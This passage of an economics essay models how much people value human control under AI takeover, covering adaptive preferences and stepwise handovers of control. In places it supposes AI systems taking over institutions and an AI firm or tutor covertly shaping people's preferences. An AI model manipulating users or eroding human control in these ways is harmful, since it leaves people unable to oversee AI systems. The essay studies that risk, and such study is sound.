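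On the scale where today's utility is 6, a fall in control to 0.1 with $b=0.5$ lowers utility by 1.15, or about 19% of the value of being alive. Avoiding a 1% risk of that fall would then be worth roughly \$19,000 a person. If people thought losing control five times as likely as extinction, preventing it would justify about as much spending as preventing extinction. This is only an illustration, but it shows how much leaving out the value of control could change the answer.

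The omission also matters for Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that takeover by an aligned, self-correcting AI is always beneficial. Suppose control falls permanently to 0.1 at takeover, the discount rate is 1%, and growth is 30% a year under AI and 1.75% without it. With logarithmic utility, $b$ would have to exceed 12 to reverse the conclusion. Hardly anyone can value control that much, since it would mean being willing to give up all but about a trillionth of one's consumption to keep it. With utility of $-1/c$, any $b$ above 0.14 reverses the conclusion, and a $b$ of 0.14 corresponds to being willing to give up a quarter of today's consumption to keep control.

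So their conclusion holds up very well under one of the two curves they consider but could quite easily fail under the other. They also define doom to include permanent disempowerment, and they give it a welfare value of zero, the same as death. Oddly, this makes disempowerment by a misaligned AI a total loss for people and disempowerment by an aligned one no loss at all. Most people's preferences presumably lie in between.

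In the more recent *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), households may veto AI development even when it would benefit society overall, because some of them stand to lose consumption and can't insure against the loss. If they are risk-averse enough, they will pay to stop it. The logic resembles the bounded case above, except that these households fear getting poorer. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) weigh human consumption against the utility of AI agents, with a parameter for how much the agents' utility counts. They argue for augmenting people's abilities to preserve human agency, though their welfare function has no separate term for the value people put on that agency.

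*The Human Utility Factor* (2026) multiplies agency by wellbeing and economic stability to get one score. A welfarist need not object to the multiplication, since a utility of $\ln c+b\ln a$ ranks outcomes just as the product $c\,a^b$ does. The formula alone doesn't show whether a measure is welfarist. That depends on whether the weight on agency reflects what the affected people would trade for it or what the designer thinks they should have.

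### Why prices may not show the weight

Economists usually infer what people value from what they buy. This works fairly well for control over one's own tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), for instance, asks people what they would pay to have an AI agent do particular jobs at home and at work. Collective control is harder to value this way because it is a public good. If humans keep control of a country's institutions, every citizen benefits, including those who did nothing to preserve that control.

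Suppose a country has 50 million adults, each of whom would give up £3,000 a year to keep its institutions under human control. An AI service offers each of them a saving of £200 a year, but each sign-up shifts some of the economy out of human hands. Assume for simplicity that every sign-up reduces human control by the same amount, and that none remains if everyone signs up. Signing up then costs each person £3,000 divided by 50 million, or less than a hundredth of a penny, through the effect of their own decision. The saving is £200, so everyone signs up, and each person ends up £2,800 a year worse off by their own valuation.

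Each sign-up imposes a total cost of £3,000, but it is spread so thinly that no one making the decision feels it. No one is confused or short-sighted, and no one's preferences have changed. An economist who looked only at purchases would conclude that people had willingly sold their control for £200. This is one way the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen while GDP and other familiar measures looked healthy.

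The example also undermines the simple welfarist reply that people who minded losing control would have refused to hand it over. A referendum can do better than individual purchases here because it lets people decide for everyone at once. In the example, they would all vote to ban the service. But each voter has almost no chance of deciding the result, so voters have little reason to study the question carefully. The vote also shows only which side won, not whether people would have paid £201 or £3,000.

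Income also distorts the money figures. Bar-Gill (2021), in *Willingness to Pay*, points out that a welfarist cares about willingness to pay only as a stand-in for utility, which nobody can observe directly. In the US data Bar-Gill uses, someone at the 70th percentile of wealth has 14.7 times as much as someone at the 30th. If both have the logarithmic utility above, with wealth standing in for consumption, and care equally about control, they would give up the same share of their wealth, so the richer one would offer 14.7 times as many dollars.

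The total amount people would pay to keep their influence would change when wealth changed hands, even if everyone cared about control as much as before. If AI pushed down wages, the people most affected would offer less just as they were losing influence.

Bar-Gill suggests a partial remedy, which is to use a single average figure for everyone when the people who benefit from a policy don't pay for it. In that case the average is a better guide to utility than each person's own figure. American regulators already use one value of life for rich and poor when they assess risks of death, and they could do the same for control. But the average is less reliable when people do pay for what they get, and everyone might well pay, through slower growth, for keeping control.

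People may also be unable to judge what they are being asked about. In *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, Sunstein (2007) describes a rich New Yorker who would pay a million dollars for a summer home in Aspen and then never use it. Sunstein thinks willingness to pay works best when well-informed people buy something with their own money in a town where everyone has the same income. A world under AI government, which nobody has lived in, meets none of these conditions.

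### Paying to keep control, or being paid to lose it

Even with a perfect survey, researchers would have to choose whether to ask how much people would pay to keep control or how much compensation they would accept for losing it. In the running example, the two answers are far apart even though the respondents are perfectly consistent. All the figures below start from today's consumption of 1 and concern a fall in control from 1 to 0.1.

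| Utility | Most they would pay to prevent it | Consumption they would need to accept it | Is a fivefold rise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln c$, $b=0.5$ | 68% of consumption | 3.2 | Yes |
| $\ln c$, $b=1$ | 90% of consumption | 10 | No |
| $-1/c$, $b=0.5$ | 54% of consumption | No amount | No |
| $-1/c$, $b=1$ | 70% of consumption | No amount | No |

Income limits what people can pay to keep control, but not how much they would require to give it up. With $\ln c$ and $b=1$, they would pay at most 0.9 to keep control and would need an extra 9 to give it up.

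An analyst who uses the wrong figure can get the answer backwards. Suppose AI offers that group the fivefold rise, an extra 4 units of consumption. The analyst asks what they would pay today to keep control, gets 0.9, subtracts it from 4 and recommends going ahead. But the change is as bad for them as halving their consumption. The analyst should have compared the 4 they would receive with the 9 they would need to make up for losing control. The two methods nearly agree for small changes, so cost-benefit analysis can often use either, but losing most of one's control is a large one.

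Limited income can't explain every gap between what people would pay for a change and what they would accept for its reverse. Sunstein asked about 35 Harvard law students how much more they would pay for water to slightly lower their risk of cancer from arsenic, and the median answer was \$50. He asked the same number of students how much they would need to be paid to accept the reverse change, and the median was \$100. Income can't explain the doubling because \$50 is too small a sum. People seem to treat losing something differently from failing to gain it, and a welfarist has to decide whether that reaction is part of what people value or a mistake.

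Bar-Gill notes that willingness to accept may be the better measure when a policy takes away something people are already entitled to. Many people would say they are entitled to govern themselves, so this seems the natural measure for control. But a citizen of a dictatorship, who has never had that control, would be asked how much they would pay to get it. The same control could then be valued many times higher in a democracy, partly because of who held power beforehand. Economists who knew the whole utility function could avoid this problem by comparing the two worlds directly. If they have only sums of money, they need a view about who is entitled to control before they can value it.

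### When markets can take autonomy into account

If control somehow had the right price, could one leave the matter to markets? The First Welfare Theorem gives the classic answer for ordinary goods. If markets are complete, everyone takes prices as given, and people always want a bit more of something, then a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Perrier works out what else is needed for this to hold when AI systems act for people and on them.

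In Perrier's version, a person's welfare is

$$W_i(x_i,r_i,s).$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the person's goods and $r_i$ for their autonomy rights, such as a right to decide something for themselves. The variable $s$ describes the public institutions everyone shares, including the rules on delegation, manipulation and liability. The model also labels each AI system as a tool, a delegate acting for someone, or a being whose own welfare counts. For a delegate $d$ with its own objective $U_d$, the difference $D(d)=U_d-W_i$ measures how far that objective departs from the welfare of the person it serves.

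The theorem then needs seven conditions:

1. The labels are settled before trading begins.
2. Every right that matters to someone's welfare has a price, or the rules assign it to someone, or institutions protect it.
3. Each delegate pursues its principal's welfare, or a charge for the divergence leads it to choose what is best for the principal anyway.
4. Nobody can manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without either paying compensation or facing regulation.
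5. Buyers can verify where things come from, how good they are, who is liable and whether an AI system is aligned.
6. Everyone takes prices as given and maximises their own welfare.
7. Welfare varies continuously, and there is always some small change in what a person can buy that would make them better off.

The proof is the classical one with a longer list of goods. Suppose some other arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person would already have bought the better bundle if they could afford it, so it must cost more than the one they have. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, so the new arrangement costs more in total. But competitive firms are already producing the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy couldn't supply the new arrangement.

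This setting is about as favourable to the welfarist reply as any could be. Each person's $W_i$ includes autonomy alongside food and housing, with no separate agency term. Perrier also shows that the harm from imperfect delegation can be limited. If an AI shopping agent's score for every affordable bundle is within some margin of the owner's true welfare, the bundle it chooses falls short of the best affordable one by at most twice that margin. If a condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the market hasn't necessarily gone wrong.

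The guarantee is limited, however, because the theorem compares only arrangements with the same institutions $s$ and the same assigned and protected rights. If AI systems run the government, that is part of $s$. A market could then satisfy all seven conditions and be efficient given AI rule, even though everyone would be better off if people ruled. Perrier acknowledges that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than what another set would allow. So the theorem covers control over one's own affairs much better than collective control, which is most of what people lose in the disputed case.

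Perrier mentions a possible extension that prices the institutions themselves, using what economists call Lindahl prices. Each person faces their own price for the public good, set so that everyone wants the same amount of it. In the country of 50 million, every adult could face a price of £200 for keeping human institutions, and all of them would choose to pay. But setting the prices requires knowing what control is worth to each person, and people who expect to pay according to their answers have a reason to understate that value.

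Money can't compensate people for losing some rights. In a companion paper on the Second Welfare Theorem, which concerns reaching a desired distribution through transfers and markets, Perrier calls an autonomy right non-fungible if no change in a person's goods could make them indifferent to a change in that right. In the bounded case, for example, if the only choice is between full control and a tenth of it, and $b$ is 0.5, no payment can make up for the loss. A government that wants such people to be as well off as before has to protect the right itself, because a larger basic income won't replace it. Welfarists can readily accept this, and here they and their critics could support the same law.

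The fourth condition is harder to satisfy. Perrier gives the example of a firm that sells an AI service cheaply while also shaping its customers' attention and preferences. The market for the service clears, and customers may be delighted with the price, but they are losing something that the price leaves out. The standard remedy is to charge the firm for the harm, as one would charge a factory for smoke. One can estimate the harm from smoke by asking the neighbours how much they mind it. But the AI firm has been shaping the preferences its customers would report, so if it has succeeded, they will say they don't mind.

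## Adaptive preferences and the appeal to idealised preferences

People can also stop minding a loss without any firm trying to change their preferences. In La Fontaine's retelling of an Aesop fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, can't reach them, and declares them sour. The social theorist Jon Elster built an argument on this story in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). If welfare consists in getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to keep them from him.

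Elster uses the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses it differently, for preferences that shift towards whatever one now has.) In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, the first version of the argument, Elster directs it at every variety of utilitarianism, including the ordinal kind, which uses only people's rankings. Economists therefore can't escape the problem by giving up on measuring utility.

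Sen applied the same thought to poverty. A beggar, a landless labourer or a wife with no say in her own household may learn to enjoy small mercies and to want only what seems attainable, because wanting more would make life unbearable. An economist who measures their welfare by how far they get what they want will find them doing fairly well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took up Sen's work in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), arguing that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes using a list of central human capabilities instead. The last item is control over one's environment, which includes being able to take part effectively in political choices, so anyone who accepts the list already has an objection to a rich world that machines run.

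### What happens to the numbers when people stop minding

In the running example, utility is $\ln c+b\ln a$, and AI raises consumption $c$ fivefold while control $a$ falls to 0.1. With $b=1$, the change is as bad as halving consumption. Now suppose that after some years without control people care less about it, and $b$ falls to 0.1. By their new preferences, life under AI is as good as having full control and consuming

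$$5\times 0.1^{0.1}\approx 3.97$$

times what people consumed before. The change that was as bad as halving consumption now looks like a fourfold rise. The share of consumption they would give up to regain full control, $1-0.1^{\,b}$, drops from 90% to 21%.

Their circumstances have not improved in the meantime. They also aren't eight times better off, because 0.5 and 3.97 come from different preferences. But a planner who always goes by current preferences will judge the handover a mistake in the early years and a great success later. A government could therefore improve its score by waiting, or by discouraging people faster.

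The reversal is more extreme with bounded utility of $-1/c$. No amount of consumption was enough when $b=1$, but a 30% rise is enough when $b=0.1$.

The figure of 0.1 is invented, and how far people really adapt is an empirical matter, but the example helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose people living under AI could regain full control by giving up some share of their consumption. If the share were below 21%, they would give it up even after adapting, and nobody would need to question their preferences. If it were above 90%, they would have refused even before adapting. It matters which preferences one uses only when the share is between these two figures. Undoing the whole change falls in that range, since returning to the old level of consumption means giving up 80%.

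### Three diagnoses

Critics of adaptive preferences agree that one shouldn't take the 21% at face value, but they disagree about why. Some of their explanations weaken the welfarist's position much less than others.

The 21% may not accurately reflect what people value. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks this is what usually happens. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose, not a craving. Someone prefers $x$ to $y$ if she would choose $x$ after thinking it over with all the relevant information, even if she doesn't crave it. On this view, the fox preferred the grapes all along, because he would jump for them as soon as they came within reach. Baber compares him to a dieter who has trained herself to walk past the cheese counter. She no longer craves Stilton, but she would be better off if someone invented a low-calorie one.

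Baber's main case is Jayamma, an Indian woman whom Nussbaum interviewed. Jayamma hauled bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, and Nussbaum took this as a sign that she had no sense of being wronged. Baber replies that Jayamma looked at how things went for other women in her position, concluded correctly that she could not do better, and spared herself the frustration. She would have taken a better job if offered one. On this view, a preference-based measure correctly counts Jayamma as badly off, because something she prefers is out of reach.

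If Baber's diagnosis fits the disputed case, $b$ never fell. People stopped talking about self-government, and perhaps stopped thinking about it, but a credible offer to restore it would reveal the full 90%. The welfarist reply would then survive, and economists would only need to ask better questions. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes a mechanism that would produce this pattern. Someone who can't have a thing, such as a promotion or a lover, habitually dwells on its faults, and the resulting distaste hides a desire that is still there. When the thing becomes available, the distaste quickly disappears.

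A better job, though, has obvious attractions even to someone who has never had one, whereas self-government takes practice and a lot of tedious reading. A person who has ignored politics for twenty years might turn down self-government even when fully informed and after careful thought. Baber's definition then implies that she really doesn't prefer it. Baber accepts that authentic cases of adaptation exist but thinks they are less common than the literature suggests. The example with $b=0.1$ is about those authentic cases.

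Nussbaum locates the problem with adaptive preferences in what people prefer. She met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to demand better, they apparently felt no anger about this. Dirty water was bad for them regardless of how they felt about it or how they came to feel that way. Similarly, if powerlessness is bad for people, it is bad for those who have come to like it.

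As with Coleman's planning agents, a welfarist can count control as part of well-being, but only by giving up the claim that preferences already cover it. The critic's case also needs more argument, because it's much easier to show that clean water is good for everyone than that a vote is. Doctors can measure what dirty water does to someone who doesn't mind drinking it, but no comparable test exists for the effects of lacking a say in fiscal policy.

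Elster thinks the problem with an adaptive preference is that it isn't autonomous, meaning roughly that the fox didn't arrive at it for himself. He admits that he can't define autonomy, and counts as autonomous whatever preferences remain after removing those that irrational processes produced. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that this is circular, since autonomy was supposed to explain what was wrong with those processes.

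Colburn proposes instead that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge, if she reflects, that the things she pursues are worth pursuing, and her reflection must be free of influences that would mean she wasn't deciding for herself. Colburn's main example is a covert influence, which is one that could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. He borrows the case of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream at the interval and think they want it because it's nice. If they learn about the trick, they have to find another reason for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only ground for believing it is that he can't reach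 them.

This explains why Elster didn't object to character planning, his term for deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics did. People who do this know why their preferences changed.

It also means that Colburn's account doesn't condemn adaptation to powerlessness as such. Imagine two citizens under AI government, both with $b=0.1$. One stopped following politics because nothing she did could affect it, knows that this is why, and sings in a choir instead. The other tells herself that elections were always squalid and that sensible people never cared about them, though she has thought so only since elections stopped mattering. Only the second citizen was influenced covertly, but both would pay 21% to have control back.

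Even for the second citizen, Colburn's account only gives a reason to distrust the 0.1. It doesn't supply a number to use instead.

### In defence of settling for less

Adapting to what one can't change is often sensible. Breakey gives the Stoic and Epicurean argument that people with hopeless desires suffer disappointment, worry about things they can't influence, and waste effort they could use elsewhere. Nussbaum herself accepts that adults are better off for having given up the childhood wish to fly. A preference can also matter a great deal even if it was formed in bad circumstances. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents, hoping to get rich, forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood. Now grown up and free of them, she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her.

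According to Breakey, the philosopher Donald Bruckner holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She must be able to keep the preference autonomously, but how she acquired it need not matter. The citizen who took up choral singing would probably pass this test.

Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that adaptation itself explains nothing. Consider a man who gives up the hope of being a concert pianist after several failed auditions, and another who stops wanting to vote after his country abolishes elections. Their preferences may have adapted in exactly the same way. If only the second man seems to have lost something he ought to have had, the adaptation can't be the reason, since both men adapted. The reason must be what happened to him or the value of what he lost. This seems right, and it should worry critics who hoped to make their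 case just by calling a preference "adaptive".

Bruckner's test faces a more serious problem, because the standpoint from which people reflect can adapt too. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but also wants not to have such disobedient desires. The second desire is a meta-preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have. If she reflects, she may well side with it against her only remaining resistance. Colburn adds that the meta-preference could itself be a reaction to living in a society with few opportunities for independent-minded women. Reflective endorsement is therefore weakest as evidence when powerlessness has most deeply shaped a person's preferences. But if critics dismiss every endorsement as a symptom of that powerlessness, nobody can show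 that they are content.

Breakey also raises the possibility that people can't fully adapt to powerlessness. When nothing they do makes any difference, people sometimes fall into what psychologists call learned helplessness. They stop trying, but they remain unhappy and still want what they wanted before. Breakey takes this as a hint that some control over one's life is a need rather than a preference that can shrink. If so, $b$ would stay at 1 while people behaved as though it had fallen. But this is only a hint, and it concerns people who are helpless in their own daily lives. Citizens in the disputed case still choose their homes, spouses and hobbies, and may never feel helpless.

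Despite this sympathy, Breakey would be cautious about letting adaptive preferences play certain roles in politics, even where they are good guides for the person who has them. So one can accept that the singer is living well, given her situation, without treating her contentment as a justification for having put her in it.

### Whose judgement?

Critics who want to protect human control seem to begin by overruling people's own judgments. If people living under AI government say they are happy with it, it is unclear what authority a philosopher has to say that they aren't, or that they shouldn't be. Baber objects that describing poor women's preferences as "deformed" portrays them as damaged victims in need of therapy, when they need better options and information about those options. Kaplow and Shavell object more generally that an analyst shouldn't decide what matters to people.

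Judging someone to be badly off doesn't license anyone to coerce them. The philosopher Serene Khader, whom Baber criticises, tries to respect this in her account of adaptive preferences. She calls preferences "inappropriately adaptive" only if they conflict with basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and could be expected to change if conditions improved. She denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. An outsider who suspects that people have such preferences has reason to talk to them and to improve their options, and their response may show that the suspicion was wrong.

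Khader's approach works well for a village water supply, but it is hard to apply to the disputed case because the loss of control there is permanent. Nobody can restore self-government for ten years to see whether people come to like it. A welfarist who takes the problem seriously therefore has a reason to keep the handover reversible, so that it remains possible to find out what people value. This reason doesn't require an agency term.

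Even if one could run the trial, the result might be hard to interpret. Suppose $b$ returned to 1 after people had governed themselves for a decade. They might have rediscovered that self-government was good for them, or they might have grown attached to it, much as they had earlier grown used to living without it.

Collective control also makes the charge of paternalism harder to answer than for wages or water. People can turn down a better job, but a country can't restore an elected parliament only for those who want one. At a price of 80% of consumption, everyone would pay, including those who would sincerely rather keep the money. The charge is much weaker before the handover, when the people about to lose control still have $b=1$. Counting their preferences overrules nobody alive at the time, though they may be overruling their own later selves.

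### Correcting preferences

The standard welfarist response to preferences that look defective is to count idealised preferences instead, the ones a person would have if informed, reflective and free of distorting influence. The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian and one of the best-known defenders of basing ethics on preferences, distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi would count only these, and he would also exclude malice and envy on moral grounds.

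Kaplow and Shavell are harder to classify. Kornhauser (2003), in *Preference, Well-Being, and Morality in Social Decisions*, describes them as letting a policymaker revise a person's preferences to match those she would have with "true beliefs and sufficient deliberation", and in their reply they accept this description as accurate. Yet they also treat the weight of a taste for fairness as a matter of fact, and in a footnote to the reply they rule out asking what people's tastes would be if they were more reflective. They draw a comparison with abstract art. A man might love it if he had the right training, but without that training a three-hour lecture on an obscure modern artist will bore him.

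The two positions are compatible if the difference lies in whether people later regret acting on their preferences. The crowd that demands a lynching will probably regret it, but the man at the lecture has nothing to regret. On that reading, an analyst should correct a preference only when the person will feel worse for having acted on it.

A rule of that kind can't deal with adaptation to powerlessness. The citizen with $b=0.1$ is at ease and will stay so, so her preference stands. The rule could even work against people who haven't yet adapted. Someone who opposes the handover today but would be content with it in twenty years looks a little like a member of the crowd, and a planner might dismiss their opposition as a passing feeling. Kaplow and Shavell don't draw this conclusion, and they were writing about courts and punishments. But their abstract art example makes it hard for them to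 say that an adapted citizen ought to care more about control than she does.

Harsanyi's version is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling regret. But it may not bring $b$ back up to 1, since adapted citizens need not be wrong about any fact. Jayamma's beliefs about her prospects were true, and in the disputed case, a citizen who believes that AI runs the economy better than a parliament would is right. Citizens who start with a weight of 0.1 and reason carefully from true beliefs may therefore keep that weight.

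Full information might include knowing what it is like to govern oneself, but a person can't learn that from a description, and living it for long enough to know might change her tastes as well as inform them. So facts and logic either leave $b$ unchanged or leave it undetermined between 0.1 and 1. To return $b$ to 1, the welfarist needs the remaining part of the definition, freedom from distorting influence.

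### What counts as a distortion

One possible criterion is that an influence distorts a preference whenever it works by limiting what a person can have. This would disqualify the adult's indifference to flying. It would also be oddly one-sided. People with $b=1$ have always lived in countries where they could vote, and they may value self-government because they are used to it. If lacking control can be a reason to discount a weight of 0.1, then having control can be a reason to discount a weight of 1. Claiming that power reveals what people value while powerlessness distorts it requires treating control as the condition people ought to be in, which already gives control a special standing.

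Colburn's idea of covert influence is more even-handed, because it applies to the powerful and the powerless alike and can be defined without mentioning power. A banker who thinks he loves public service, when he really loves being important, fails in the same way as the fox. But the welfarist still has to explain why a covert influence should disqualify a preference. Colburn appeals to the value of autonomy. He accepts that people who don't think autonomy is valuable won't find his account persuasive, but adds that they would then have to explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences.

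The best explanation a welfarist can give of what makes an influence on preferences distorting probably comes from Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They treat preferences as evidence of welfare and deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. The evidence is reliable when people are thinking of their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. A distorting influence is one that makes a person a worse judge of what is good for her. The fox is a bad judge of the grapes because his opinion of them doesn't depend on how they taste. This account gives agency no value for its own sake.

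The appeal to idealised preferences requires some independent idea of how much control matters, because without one we can't tell whether powerlessness has made people bad judges of it. Hausman and McPherson hold that welfare economics can get by without a philosophical theory of well-being. That may be true for most goods, because most people are decent judges of things like whether they like their flat. But when people have long lacked control, their preferences are doubtful evidence of how much it matters, and there is little to check them against. An economist can spot warning signs, such as opinions that flip as soon as the options change, but can't derive a value for $b$ from them.

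So the welfarist can define distortion without giving agency independent standing, but such a definition doesn't settle what control is worth. Definitions that would settle it in favour of $b=1$ seem to require the premise that people ought to have control.

Imagining a covert influence that does good can show which view someone holds. Suppose an AI tutor secretly and gradually leads a reckless young woman to care about her health and her friends, and she becomes a better judge of her own interests. On Hausman and McPherson's account, nothing has gone wrong with her preferences, but on Colburn's she has lost some autonomy. Anyone who objects to the tutor's methods while agreeing that she is better off in every other way values agency for its own sake.

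That objection would still fall short of what critics of the AI models want. Autonomy in Colburn's sense is control over how one's values form, and people could have plenty of it in a country that machines govern. They might argue freely about how to live and decide, well informed and unmanipulated, that they don't care who sets the tax rate. To connect control over values with control over government, a critic needs a further causal claim, such as Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people who lose control of the economy and the state will lose control of culture too.

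### Does the repaired view still differ from an agency term?

Let $b^*$ be the weight a person's idealised preferences give control. A welfarist who counts idealised preferences uses

$$\ln c+b^*\ln a=\big(\ln c+b\ln a\big)+(b^*-b)\ln a.$$

The bracketed part is utility according to current preferences. The rest gives control more weight than those preferences give it, and it enters the sum exactly as an agency term would. For an adapted citizen with $b=0.1$ and $b^*=1$, the extra weight is 0.9. Critics could fairly say that the welfarist has added the agency term that the welfarist reply called unnecessary.

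The resemblance isn't complete because, unlike an agency term with a fixed weight, the extra weight depends on the person and disappears when $b^*=b$. The table compares them for three kinds of citizen, given the fivefold rise in consumption. Each figure under a measure is the level of consumption that, with full control, would be just as good as AI government, so a figure above 1 favours AI government.

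| Citizen | $b$ | $b^*$ | Current preferences | Idealised preferences | Current preferences plus a fixed 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 0.1 | 1 | 3.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Content on reflection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 0.5 |
| Never adapted | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

A welfarist who appeals to idealised preferences and a planner who adds a fixed bonus for human agency agree exactly about the citizen whose preferences are adaptive. They disagree about a citizen who would still choose AI government on reflection, with full information and no distorting influence. The welfarist accepts her preference, while the planner counts the world she would choose as a loss.

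For the citizen who never adapted, the fivefold rise is too small both by her own preferences and under the fixed bonus. With a twentyfold rise, the change is as good as doubling her consumption by her own preferences, but as bad as losing three quarters of it under the fixed bonus. She would take the offer, and the planner would refuse it on her behalf. If everyone were like her, or like the citizen who is content on reflection, the agency term would conflict with unanimous and well-considered preferences. Kaplow and Shavell proved that this conflict is unavoidable, and here the critic can't attribute it to adaptation.

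A critic could avoid these cases by applying the bonus only to people whose indifference comes from powerlessness. The measure would then match the repaired welfarist's, and the two sides would disagree only about what to call it. A critic who keeps the fixed bonus has to explain why control is valuable when a person has thought hard about it, under the best conditions, and doesn't want it given what they would have to give up. Some critics answer, for example, that humanity ought to direct its own future whatever its members would prefer, but no welfarist can accept this.

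In practice, it may be very hard to tell citizens who have adapted from those who are content on reflection. Both behave the same way and name the same price, 21% of consumption, so a survey taken long after a permanent handover would not distinguish them. To learn which group is more common, an economist would have to study people before they lose control, or people who lose it and can get it back.

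## Formal models of preferences that change

Economists could also model how preferences change and then judge the whole sequence of changes, without first deciding when people saw things correctly. The most developed attempt is by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he compares judging a society by preferences it has shaped to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. The rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

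Von Weizsäcker's first result, from 1971, covered only two goods. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he recalls that nobody followed it up because many theorists thought it couldn't be extended. The 2005 paper extended it to any number of goods, and in 2024 he published a book-length version that also deals with advertising and imitation.

George Stigler and Gary Becker had avoided the difficulty in 1977, in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", by assuming that everyone has the same, unchanging tastes. They thought that attributing a difference in behaviour to taste explains nothing, and that economists should look for a difference in circumstances. On this view, if citizens stopped paying for self-government, the explanation would be something other than a change in taste, perhaps a lack of practice. Von Weizsäcker accepts that one can predict behaviour without mentioning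 preferences, but he thinks a theory of a free society needs them because they represent what people are entitled to decide for themselves. As people become freer, more depends on their preferences, so it becomes harder for economists to ignore where those preferences come from.

### Improvements that never go round in a circle

He assumes that preferences favour the status quo. If someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris once she has moved there and got used to it. Someone who would rather stay in Berlin might come to prefer Paris if she had to move. In general, if a person prefers $y$ to $x$ when she is used to $x$, she still prefers $y$ when she is used to $y$. Fixed tastes satisfy this condition trivially, so the theory includes Stigler and Becker's case.

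An improving sequence is a chain of situations in which people prefer each one to the last, judged by their preferences at the time of the move. With some kinds of preferences, such a chain can leave people much worse off. Suppose utility is $\ln c+b\ln a$, as in the running example, and people value control more the less of it they have, so that $b=1/a$. Starting from $c=1$ and $a=1$, they willingly give up half their control for 2.05 times the consumption. Now $b=2$, and they willingly give up 74% of their consumption to get the lost control back. They end with full control and about half the consumption they started with.

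Von Weizsäcker's first theorem is that this can't happen if preferences favour the status quo. An improving sequence then never leads back to its starting point. The proof is short if one can compare how happy people are under different tastes. Let $U(x;q)$ be someone's happiness in situation $x$ with preferences $q$, and let $q(x)$ be the preferences of someone who has adapted to $x$. Suppose people are happiest in any situation once they have adapted to it. Then

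$$U(x_0;q(x_0))<U(x_1;q(x_0))\leq U(x_1;q(x_1))<U(x_2;q(x_1))\leq\dots$$

Each move makes the person happier, and adapting afterwards never makes them less happy, so they can't be back at $x_0$.

This version compares utility levels across different tastes, which Kaplow and Shavell's proof did not do. The full proof uses only rankings but needs more conditions. Preferences must be continuous, and more of everything must be better. Indifference curves from two different preferences can meet at most once. With more than two goods, it must also be possible to replace a roundabout route with a more direct one.

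Some extra conditions are essential, as von Weizsäcker shows with a counterexample involving three baskets of goods. The same example works with cities. In Berlin, a woman ranks Paris first, Berlin second and Rome third. In Paris, she ranks Rome first, Paris second and Berlin third. In Rome, she ranks Berlin first, Rome second and Paris third. She never regrets a move after making it, so her preferences favour the status quo, but she still moves from Berlin to Paris to Rome and back to Berlin.

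The second theorem is a converse of the first. Suppose improving sequences never circle, and what people end up buying at given prices and incomes doesn't depend on their initial tastes. Then preferences must favour the status quo, and there is a single ranking $V$ that stays fixed while tastes change. $V(y)$ is higher than $V(x)$ exactly when an improving sequence leads from $x$ to $y$. An economist could in principle work out $V$ from what people buy in the long run.

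So far this shows where people could end up, but not whether they would be better off there. To address that, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom, under which people prefer an improving sequence to staying put, even though they know it will change their tastes. This is a kind of meta-preference, but he deliberately keeps it minimal. He is wary of giving people a full ranking of the preferences they might have, because economists who do so usually treat that ranking as fixed, which brings back fixed tastes.

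### Handing over control in instalments

To apply the theory to control, suppose people give control a weight equal to the amount they are used to having, so $b$ always equals current $a$. This rule is invented, but it favours the status quo. People start at $c=1$ and $a=1$, and AI systems offer them three deals in turn, with time to adapt after each. Each deal halves their control and raises their consumption.

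| Deal | Control | $b$ when they decide | Smallest rise they would accept | Rise on offer | Overall result by original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 0.5 | 1 | 2-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.10 |
| Second | 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.41-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Third | 0.25 to 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.19-fold | 1.3-fold | 0.54 |

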